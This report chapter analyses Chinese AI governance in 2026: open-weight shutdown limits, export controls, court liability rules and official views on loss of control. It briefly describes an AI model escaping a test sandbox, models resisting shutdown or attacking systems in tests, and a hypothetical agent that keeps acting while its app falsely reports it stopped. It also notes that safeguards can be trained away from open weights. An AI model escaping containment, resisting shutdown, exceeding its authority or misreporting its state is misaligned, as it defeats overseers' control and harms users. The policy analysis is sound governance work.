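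Export rules might give developers another reason to test. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code and limits on exporting those that discover software vulnerabilities (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)). A company that wanted to sell a model abroad might have to find out how well the model could hack. But the proposal doesn't require safety tests, and export controls wouldn't cover a model used only in China, which could be just as dangerous.

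A general AI law could go further. The government has not published a draft, but scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed one. It would create a dedicated AI regulator, require licences for high-risk AI activities, and place special duties on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products (Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*). If training a very capable model counted as a high-risk activity, a developer might have to show its test plan before training began.

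## Can a model be shut down once its weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, a shutdown can reach only some of its copies. A developer can switch off its own service within minutes, and Chinese regulators can give orders to companies that host the model in China. But nobody can reliably stop copies that run abroad or on private machines. This limits any emergency shutdown in China, where many of the strongest models are open-weight.

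Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it on their own servers and train it further. People have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to official figures quoted in the People's Daily report *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (谷, 2026). The number of working copies is unknown, because one user may download the same model many times and another may install a single download on a thousand servers.

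### Withdrawing Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful example because people already have reason to worry about it. It got past the sandbox in the British AI Security Institute's test in August 2026. That result alone doesn't show how often K3 would do the same in ordinary use, but if later tests were alarming enough, Moonshot might want to switch K3 off everywhere.

Moonshot would start by shutting down its own app and its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. It controls both, so it can do this without anyone's help, and regulators can order it to do so.

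Moonshot could then take down the official download page and ask other sites to remove their copies of the files. That would prevent most new downloads, but people who already had the weights would keep them and could upload them again under another name.

Chinese cloud companies and app makers may run copies too. Regulators could order them to stop, and the CAC's lists of filed services and registered applications would help them find the ones that serve the public, but not a manufacturer that rents servers and runs K3 only for its own engineers. The cloud company knows that the manufacturer uses a lot of chips, but it may not know which model runs on them.

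Copies abroad are outside the CAC's jurisdiction, so Moonshot would have to rely on persuasion and its licence. K3's licence requires companies that offer the model as a service and have annual revenue above $20 million to negotiate separate terms (李代丽, 2026, *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？*). The clause's purpose is commercial, but Moonshot should also learn from the negotiations who the large hosts are, and it could write a shutdown duty into each contract. DeepSeek V4 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the model with almost no conditions, so their developers have no such leverage.

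Some foreign copies also have new names. People's Daily Online (人民网) reported in August 2026 that more and more overseas AI companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. In Singapore, for example, developers built the multilingual model SEA-LION v4 on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba found a dangerous fault in the original, someone would have to test each model built on it separately, because further training might have removed the fault, left it unchanged or made it worse.

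Private copies are the hardest to find, although the largest models are somewhat easier to trace because they need so much hardware. K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the 南风窗 magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least eight AI chips with 140 gigabytes each. Few people have that at home, so investigators could concentrate on data centres and organizations with their own servers. But a criminal group with the right hardware could run K3 offline for years without anyone knowing. A smaller model that fits on a laptop would be practically impossible to track down.

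Open weights rule out only the widest of the five scopes of shutdown, which range from stopping one action to stopping every copy of a model. A hospital that runs K3 on its own servers can still block a payment, cancel an agent's passwords or cut the power. It doesn't need to ask Moonshot, so a local stop is easier than with a model on someone else's servers.

### TC260's complaints about open and closed models

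In the third edition of its Framework, TC260 lists unreliable safety mechanisms as a risk for both open and closed models. People may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can update or repair every copy of the model.

The safeguards can be removed because developers usually spend only a fairly short stage near the end of training teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and the download doesn't include the developer's online filters.

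An open model is difficult to repair because it doesn't update automatically. A phone maker that finds a security flaw can send a fix to every phone. Moonshot can publish a better version of K3, but each user has to hear about it, download it and replace the old one. A user who prefers the old version, perhaps because it obeys more requests, can keep it.

In the same paragraph, TC260 criticizes closed models because their developers alone design the safeguards, outsiders can't easily audit the rules, users can't adjust them, and the safeguards may misjudge the situation. Hugging Face seems to have had this last problem when restricted American models proved less useful than GLM-5.2 for analysing the July 2026 break-in.

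These weaknesses are not equally serious in an emergency. Opaque safeguards make it harder to know whether a closed model is safe, but its developer can still shut it down if it isn't.

### The export controls of October 2026

China's most direct attempt to control where models go is a proposal to expand its export controls. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The official text, Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), invited comments until 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, it also requires companies to register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control.

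The annex would restrict a large model's core technology if it meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the ten most capable models in the world.

A model can easily meet one condition but not another. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters to process each token (a short piece of text). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter in use for each token in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 36 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly a ninth of the compute threshold, but the model would still qualify because of its total number of parameters.

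By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. The third condition is also the least stable, since a model that meets it could drop out of the top ten a month later because a competitor released a better one.

The ministries would also restrict models of any size trained on China's "important data" and ban exports of those trained on its "core data" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The thresholds for agents are based on what the system can do. For example, an agent's planning technology would qualify if it could split a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. Coordinating at least 60 agents at once, or choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools, could also qualify. The Agent Opinions contain no such numbers, so regulators could start from these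 thresholds if they ever wanted stricter safety rules for the most autonomous agents.

The proposal doesn't cover weights that are already public. K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong (荣) expects no real restrictions on their open versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold, but its weights aren't public, so the exemption doesn't apply.

Future open releases would get nearly the same freedom. They would qualify for automatic licences, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in an official Q&A that companies would basically be able to export as soon as they filed the paperwork. The table shows how the ministries would treat a model in the restricted category and whether its developer could still switch it off.

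| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment | Could the developer stop it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No export licence | Yes |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence | Usually not |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | Yes |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | Only if the contract or software allows it |
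| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence | No |

A company would face more scrutiny for installing a frontier model at one foreign bank than for publishing the model's weights. This is inconsistent with how the spokesperson justified automatic licences for a developer's own overseas cloud, which was by saying that the risk there is relatively controllable. By that logic, publishing the weights should be the hardest kind of export to license, because the developer gives up control completely.

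The temporary registration also seems light. Six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to Stan. The form includes questions about the recipient, destination and intended use. These make sense for a sale to one customer, but a developer can't answer them about a file that anyone can download.

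### Safety or strategic advantage?

The commerce ministry presents the controls partly as a safety measure. In the Q&A, its spokesperson mentioned the danger of technology getting out of control (失控) and spreading improperly, and promised to keep AI "always under human control", a phrase TC260 uses in the Framework's principle on preventing loss of control. The proposed ban on exporting AI tools that generate and mutate malicious code fits this aim well.

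Much of the rest looks like industrial policy. The same announcement covers methods for making solar panels. The three conditions for large models concern size and rank, not whether a model can break into computers, copy itself or resist shutdown. The ministries also plan to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This plan can be defended on safety grounds, like DeepSeek's release tiers, but a country protecting its lead would do the same.

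荣 says the proposal starts a stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first, and connects it to Manus, the agent company that moved its headquarters to Singapore and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. The timing is a little awkward for Beijing, because only a month earlier TC260 had complained in the Framework about countries that use export controls to hold back others' development.

Beijing probably sees open release as an advantage in its own right, since a government that wanted only to keep its technology to itself wouldn't automatically approve the free release of its best models. By mid-November, Chinese models had been the most used on OpenRouter, an international marketplace for AI models, for 29 weeks in a row, according to 谷. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, foreigners get the model but the people who can build the next one stay in China, whereas when Meta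 buys the company, it also gets the staff and their unpublished methods.

The United States briefly took a stricter approach. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its closed Mythos and Fable models or sharing them with foreigners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government. The order restricted models that Anthropic could still switch off, while the Chinese proposal would require little more than paperwork from companies that publish weights, which nobody can recall.

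Safety and strategy therefore both seem to have shaped the proposal, but strategy explains more of its details. The proposal would do little to stop a dangerous open model from spreading.

### What people gain from open weights

Outsiders can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. They can test it without filters, look for backdoors, and repeat another team's experiment on the same version. The developer of a closed model can offer similar access, but it decides who gets it and may replace the model soon afterward.

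Open models also help with defence, as Hugging Face found. A security team can run one on its own computers without sending details of an attack to another company or waiting for permission to study malicious code.

Open weights also benefit ordinary users. 谷 points out that organizations can keep private data on their own servers, and that developing countries can get advanced AI cheaply. The screen manufacturer BOE has built an AI model for factories on Chinese open models. It detects microscopic defects on the production line, works out a repair and directs the machines that carry it out.

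A developer that could switch off every copy of its model could also stop BOE's production lines, and so could a government or hacker who gained control of the switch. Many users choose open weights because they don't want anyone else to have that power. A universal off switch would take away much of what they value, and a determined user could probably remove it anyway.

Nobody can undo the mistake of publishing a dangerous model's weights. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, worries about open models with advanced cyber, biological or military abilities, which people could copy, strip of their safeguards and run in private, according to *開放權重之爭* (knightmare, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger on the Taiwanese site iThome. He does not object to all open weights. The blogger notes that both sides of the open-weights debate have money at stake. Closed developers charge for access, while chip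 makers and cloud companies earn more when more people run their own models.

The benefits of open weights clearly outweigh the risks for a model that inspects screens or translates Malay. The case for open weights is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because outside inspection helps little if inspectors find the danger after thousands of people have the file. For a model that could help with hacking, the case depends partly on timing, since defenders need a chance to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool.

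### What can developers and hosts still do?

The most useful precautions come before the weights are public. A developer can first give the model to a few testers, then offer it through its own service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. It can halt or undo the release at every stage except the last. Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3. Moonshot waited much less time with its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching it on 23 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Twelve days is enough to notice some obvious problems, but hardly enough for outsiders to test the model thoroughly and the company to retrain it.

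Moonshot also tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so someone can undo the refusal training and get at it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes data, skill and computing power.

The filtering reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot's customers want. The approach might work better for biological weapons, where more of the dangerous knowledge is specialized.

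Filtering is also mainly a defence against misuse by people. It is hard to see what training data a developer could delete to stop a model from resisting shutdown, because a model could resist by changing a script or ending a program, and both are part of ordinary computer work.

After a model is released, regulators can best intervene through the companies that host open models. They could require these companies to record which large open models their customers run, keep someone on call and be able to disconnect a customer quickly. This would work best for models as large as K3, because few organizations own enough chips to run one without a cloud provider. It would also reduce customers' privacy, which is why some of them choose open models.

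An organization that runs its own copy of a model has to take over work that the developer would otherwise do. TC260 wants developers, service providers and users each to have clear safety responsibilities, and it warns that attackers can tamper with weights or plant backdoors in them. A hospital that downloads a model should therefore check that it has the original file, add its own filters, keep track of reported faults and practise switching the system off. It also needs someone on call at all hours who can shut the model down, because a developer such as Moonshot can't stop the hospital's copy.

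## Which of these requirements are binding, and who is liable?

China's binding AI rules mostly concern content, labelling, network security and incident reporting. No rule in force clearly requires the developer of a frontier model or an agent to build an emergency stop. A developer that doesn't build one could still have to pay damages if its system harmed someone, because in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply ordinary liability law to AI.

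The table lists the instruments roughly from strongest to weakest. "None" in the sanction column means regulators can't punish a company just for ignoring the instrument. They can still punish the same conduct if it breaks another law, for example if an agent leaks personal data.

| What it asks | Instrument | Binding on companies? | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect networks and prepare for security incidents | Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Fines of up to 10 million yuan | Amended version in force since 1 January 2026 |
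| Assess and file public AI services; stop and report illegal content | Interim Measures on generative AI | Yes | Warning, public criticism, correction order, suspension | In force since August 2023 |
| Report cybersecurity incidents within hours | CAC incident reporting rules | Yes | Heavier penalties for late or dishonest reports with serious consequences | In force since 1 November 2025 |
| Assess the risks of devices with preinstalled agents | MIIT network approval requirements | Yes | No approval to connect to public networks | Announced in November 2026 |
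| Label AI-generated content | Mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 | Yes | Warnings and correction orders so far | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| Meet basic security requirements for public agents | Mandatory standard on agent applications | Only once it takes effect | Not yet known | Being drafted |
| Pass tests of training data and answers | Recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Formally no, but the filing process relies on it | The filing may fail | In force since 1 November 2025 |
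| Identify agents and connect them to one another | GB/Z guidance series | No | None | Published in June 2026 |
| Secure agents' dealings with each other and with tools | Draft security guide | No | None | Draft published in July 2026 |
| Prepare for AI incidents and handle them | TC260 emergency guide | No | None | Published in September 2025 |
| Prevent loss of control, including through emergency stops | AI Safety Governance Framework | No | None | Version 3.0 published on 14 September 2026 |
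| Keep agents within the user's authorization; detect, block and undo improper actions | Agent Opinions | No | None | Issued on 8 May 2026 |

The texts that deal most directly with loss of control have the least legal force, though the planned mandatory standard could change that for agents offered to the public.

### Did the Agent Opinions become enforceable in July?

The Agent Opinions, which the three agencies issued in May, are a policy opinion, and a policy opinion never becomes enforceable against a company. Some commentators mistakenly give 15 July 2026 as the date the Opinions became enforceable.

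The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July, are binding rules on AI companions. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). The confusion may come from articles that treat the two texts together, such as Zhao's, which presents the documents on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI as three developments of July 2026.

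### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, for the first time since the law took effect in 2017, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment added Article 20, the law's first article on AI. Under Article 20, quoted in full in the People's Daily report *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金歆, 2026), the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, promotes training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, strengthens "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision", and promotes the use and healthy development of AI.

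Article 20 sets out what the state should do, so a company can't violate it. CSET likewise describes the law's new AI provisions as language about state support. But the article gives regulators a statutory basis for any binding rules they later write on monitoring AI risks. Such rules would be harder to challenge than rules based on a policy opinion.

The amendment also raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, according to Mills. The fines apply to the law's cybersecurity duties, including a requirement from the original law that network operators have an emergency plan for security incidents and use it when one occurs. A company that let an agent run through its customers' systems for hours because it had no plan might break the law. If it had a plan but no circuit breaker, regulators would have a weaker case. The maximum fine is also small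 for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

### Where is the general AI law?

China still has no general AI law, as the Supreme People's Court noted when it published its guidance. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better AI legislation and work on rules that divide responsibility among developers, operators and users. In August 2026, China told the United Nations that it was speeding up its research on AI legislation.

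Scholars have been drafting AI laws for more than three years. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which DigiChina published in English and labelled unofficial. Concordia AI's newsletter covered expert drafts again in October 2026. The academy's proposals for licences and for special duties on foundation model developers could apply to frontier laboratories. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend the development of high-risk AI comes closest to a legal emergency stop. None of these proposals is binding, and the government hasn't published a draft of its own.

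Scholars also disagree about how to organize such a law. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, criticizes calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. It argues that these calls present bias, job losses and loss of control as if they were all arriving at once, and that a law built around a list of risks could fail to reflect what the technology can do. This argument could support regulating less, but it could also support stricter rules for the few models with the most dangerous abilities, which the Agent Opinions' risk tiers may miss.

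### What the Supreme People's Court told judges

People are already bringing AI lawsuits, so judges have to decide them before there is an AI law. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, an opinion with 24 points on how to decide AI disputes. It guides lower courts in applying the Civil Code and other existing laws, and is not a new statute.

Unless a law provides otherwise, a person or company is liable only if it was at fault, for example by failing to take reasonable care. To decide whether it was, judges consider how people used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do. They also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage.

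The court lists autonomy as a factor but does not explain what effect it has. More autonomy probably raises the developer's duty of care and lowers the user's, since a user who approves every payment can prevent more mistakes than one who only sets a goal.

The court adds a notice rule for content. A provider whose chatbot generates a false story that damages someone's reputation is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim complains. The rule doesn't suit agents well, because a victim's money may be gone before they can complain. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (姜佩杉, 2026), published in the court's newspaper, reports that the court's adjudication committee left open the possibility of liability without a complaint when a violation is obvious.

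Physical AI products face stricter liability. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* (孙昊亮, 2026) that self-driving cars and other such products come under product liability because they can directly injure people and damage property. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Judges assess defects by considering the product's purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how much control the user had. Robots presumably come under the same rule.

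Sun contrasts these products with generative AI, which mainly produces digital information and doesn't directly injure anyone. Agents blur this distinction, because even one that runs only as software can empty a bank account or switch off a pump.

### What cars show about control

Chinese law is most developed for cars, where courts have had to decide whether the person or the machine was in control. In February 2026, China's top court published guiding cases under which a driver who switches on assisted driving remains fully responsible for driving safely, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026).

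The September opinion makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid liability by blaming the driver. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause a crash, the victim can claim from both the manufacturer and the driver. The National Business Daily report *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (刘曦, 2026) describes some crashes in which the assisted driving system switched itself off about a second before impact and told the driver to take over. A company could design an AI agent the same way, so that it asked for human approval only when the damage was almost certain.

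A draft revision of the traffic safety law, which legislators first discussed in August 2026, would go further. It would penalize the manufacturer or importer when a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, but nothing similar exists for software agents.

### A developer with no working stop

Suppose a company in Suzhou sells bakeries an agent that orders ingredients without asking for approval. One morning the agent misreads a price list and starts ordering far too much butter. By 10:00 it has cost one bakery 20,000 yuan. The owner presses "stop", and the app shows that the agent has stopped, but it keeps ordering until evening and costs her another 80,000 yuan.

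The owner could sue for breach of contract. If she instead argued that the company was at fault, she would have a good case for the 80,000 yuan. The agent was highly autonomous, and the risk of bad orders was obvious. With ordinary engineering, the company could have made the button cancel the agent's access to the ordering system. The owner also reacted promptly and had no other way to control the agent.

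The first 20,000 yuan is harder to recover, because a working stop button would not have prevented that loss. She would have to show a different fault, such as the lack of a spending limit. If she had noticed the problem at 10:00 but waited until noon to press the button, the court might also reduce her damages.

The company's logs would be important evidence. According to *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程子姣, 2026), a Beijing News commentary, if the holder of a document or data file refuses without good reason to produce it, a court can accept the other side's account of what it would show. This rule helps the other side only if the company kept logs.

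If few agent companies had reliable stops, the Suzhou company could argue in its defense that it had been as careful as the rest of the industry. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court found a chatbot provider not liable for a false answer. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the provider had used technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate, and had warned users about mistakes. The Suzhou company's argument would be weaker because its app falsely reported that the agent had stopped.

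If the company sold a warehouse robot with the same faulty button and the robot injured a worker, the worker wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. The button's failure would be strong evidence of a defect, because it would leave the user unable to stop the robot when control matters most.

If someone died, prosecutors might consider a charge of criminal negligence. In *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (周光权, 2026), Zhou Guangquan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues that negligence should depend mainly on whether the designer could control the risk and built in safeguards that were reasonable given the technology of the time. Under this theory, the designer needn't have foreseen the exact accident, but a vague sense of unease isn't enough for liability. A developer that released a dangerous robot without any working stop would risk conviction. Zhou also wants to limit punishment and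 accepts that the law should permit some risk from useful technology. Courts don't have to follow his theory.

### Less liability for open models?

The result could differ if the bakery had downloaded an open-weight model and run the agent itself. The court tells judges to distinguish between open and closed models according to their risks and how far each party can control them. A developer that can't stop copies run by other people may therefore be less liable for harm those copies cause.

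The court also lets judges excuse developers who provide code modules free as open source and disclose the modules' functions and safety risks. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained on CCTV News (央视新闻) that these developers can't control what happens later. But the exemption is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it may not cover a runaway purchasing agent. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as a code module.

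Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, supports an exemption for non-commercial, fully open-source AI systems but accepts that open release may increase misuse. The exemption would encourage sharing, but it would give developers the least legal reason to be careful with the models that are hardest to shut down. A court could reduce this problem by separately judging the decision to publish a model, because the developer can test before release whether it resists shutdown.

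Damages are a poor remedy for the worst dangers. A laboratory whose model resists shutdown owes nothing until someone suffers harm, and the losses from a catastrophe could far exceed the company's assets. The opinion lets courts act earlier only when a person faces irreparable harm from, say, a fake sexual video. That person can ask for an injunction ordering an AI provider to take measures at once. But the injunction protects personal rights such as reputation and privacy, so the bakery probably couldn't use it to stop the orders.

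### Has anyone been punished for what an agent did?

The known enforcement cases mostly concern content and labels. In April 2026, the CAC told local offices to act against the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly. The offices issued warnings and correction orders, according to Mills. All three apps belong to ByteDance, so regulators were willing to take on a large company. The labelling standard had been in force for only seven months.

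The courts' best-known AI liability cases are also about content. Besides the Hangzhou decision, the court's newspaper mentions a case in which a provider was held liable after its AI made up criminal charges against someone.

One privacy case comes closer to an agent's conduct because it concerned what the software did rather than the text it produced. According to the People's Daily report on the Cybersecurity Law, investigators found that a Beijing company's app recorded which other apps its users installed and deleted, even when it wasn't in use. When users created AI portraits, it also used storage permissions it didn't need. But the app presumably worked as its developer designed it, while an agent that finds and uses a password may be doing something its developer never wanted.

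No publicly known penalty or judgment appears to involve an AI agent exceeding its instructions. Regulators restricted OpenClaw in state bodies in early 2026 as a precaution, without punishing anyone for what it had done. Some cases may not have been publicized, and agents have been in wide use for only a short time.

### Can a voluntary text work as a yardstick?

The Supreme People's Court's opinion supports the legal scholar Wen Yuheng's view that regulators can use the Framework as a yardstick, because judges also need a way to decide what a careful developer would have done. The bakery's lawyer could use the Framework against the Suzhou company to show that the danger was well known and that experts had recommended emergency stops a year earlier.

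The objection is that companies have little reason to spend money on a recommendation that carries no penalty, especially when a competitor may release its model first. The labelling rules partly support this objection. Three of the country's most popular AI apps fell short of them, even though the standard was precise and regulators could punish companies that ignored it.

An inspector can check whether an image has a label, but TC260's advice on circuit breakers is too vague to check in the same way. A company could install a shutdown button, never test it, and say that it had followed the Framework.

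Voluntary guidance probably has the most influence on companies that need something from the state, such as a filing number or a hospital contract, because officials might ask whether they have followed it. A laboratory training a frontier model for its own use needs no such approval, and officials may never ask whether anyone can stop the model.

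## How seriously does Beijing take the risk, at home and in diplomacy?

China's leaders have warned about losing control of AI more openly since 2025, but they have given up little to prevent it. The government is working on binding rules for AI agents that exceed their authority, but it has responded to the danger of an AI taking power from humans mostly with speeches, voluntary guidance and talks. China and the United States have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but neither has published a plan for jointly stopping a dangerous model.

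### What the leaders have said

In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. According to the official summary, he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

Xi repeated the list on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and this time he explicitly mentioned loss of control. He said the world had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in a translation quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Straits Times reported that he also told the authorities to watch both intrinsic and derivative risks, two of the three categories in TC260's Framework. Two months later, TC260 included almost the same list of measures in the Framework's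 third edition. Officials often cite a leader's words to justify new projects, so the speech may help those who want money for emergency testing.

Premier Li Qiang had given a similar warning in June, at the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian. He said humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage. Li also mentioned jobs, security and ethics. If the summary is accurate, he was warning about humanity as a whole, so he probably meant more than the misbehavior of consumer products such as phone assistants.

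In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". TC260 did not recommend circuit breakers until two years later.

MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, chose these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. Its memo leaves out statements that suggest otherwise. The memo also quotes scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who help lead CnAISDA and have warned that AI could threaten human survival. These scientists may influence officials but can't issue rules.

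### Signs of a lower priority

The think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority was CAICT, the research institute under MIIT. In a 58-page report of 24 November 2025, it ranked risks by how severe and how likely they were, and by the maturity of the technology involved. AI Safety in China summarizes the results:

| Priority | CAICT's example or description | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
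| High | No specific example | Severe, likely and already present in current systems |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited threat so far |

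The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to severity. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen this year and will cost 10 million yuan, while a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening and would cost a trillion. The catastrophe's expected loss is a billion yuan, a hundred times the leak's. CAICT would apparently still deal with the leak first. This is reasonable if officials can do something useful about leaks now but don't yet know how to prevent the catastrophe. CAICT also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

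The ranking is also a year old, so it predates the break-in at Hugging Face and CAICT's report that some models had attacked real systems in its own tests. CAICT might now give misbehaving agents a higher priority without changing its view of artificial general intelligence.

The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, gave a similar impression in November 2025. One of its expert committees warned of dangers to human survival, but AI Safety in China found that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and ignored AI safety. Xi's Shanghai speech suggests that AI safety has since become a higher political priority.

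Beijing still puts development first. China's latest five-year plan makes using AI one of its main strategies for growth, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Some business leaders want to go faster. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that American companies were debating. But Kimi K3 had already got around a test sandbox in August, and DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a company paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

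State Security Minister Chen Yixin was more worried about American AI. In an article on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released the third edition, he warned that American models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos, posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. He presumably meant misuse by foreign governments or criminals, rather than a model that nobody can stop. But Chen's job is to protect China from foreign threats, so his article doesn't show that he dismisses the risk of losing control of AI.

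### Why does Beijing talk about human control?

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told The Guardian that there is "more common ground than people might assume" between the Chinese government and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. He pointed to the Framework's treatment of agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

Another explanation is that Beijing wants to lead. Roytburg (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that talking about human control lets China present itself as the responsible power while President Donald Trump rejects regulation. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared falling behind. The legal scholar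 Zhou Hui openly argues that China should regulate AI partly to influence global rules.

Roytburg also notes that Xi's words at the White House in September closely resembled speeches at the UN Security Council a day earlier. But Xi had used the same phrase in Shanghai in July, so he didn't need to borrow it from the UN.

Thorbecke thinks Xi's own interest in maintaining political order gives him a reason to cooperate on AI risks. A ruling party that wants to control information and organizations would dislike an uncontrollable AI even if it posed no threat to humanity. The CAC's background in policing online speech fits this explanation.

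These motives can coexist, and Xi would probably call for human control of AI under any of them, so we can't tell from his speeches which matters most. The table lists other evidence to look for.

| Main motive | What Beijing would probably do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a real danger | Accept costs, such as delaying Chinese models or testing them inside laboratories | A mandatory agent standard is in progress, but no rule requires tests for resistance to shutdown |
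| Leading global governance | Build international bodies and address foreign audiences | The new cooperation organization; official English versions of the Framework; Xi's speech in Shanghai |
| Political control | Concentrate on systems that reach the public, and enforce speech rules first | The filing system covers public services; most known penalties concern content and labels |

The evidence fits the last two motives better, though the work on agents shows some practical concern about safety. Xi's immediate audience for his 2025 remarks was the party leadership, which also suggests that the concern is not only for show abroad.

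A binding rule for models that laboratories use only internally would be much stronger evidence of sincere concern, because it would cost companies money, do little to control public speech and win China few admirers abroad. Another good test would be whether Beijing promptly told Washington about a dangerous incident involving a Chinese model, since a government that cared mainly about its image would be tempted to keep quiet.

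### The response to calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. The foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

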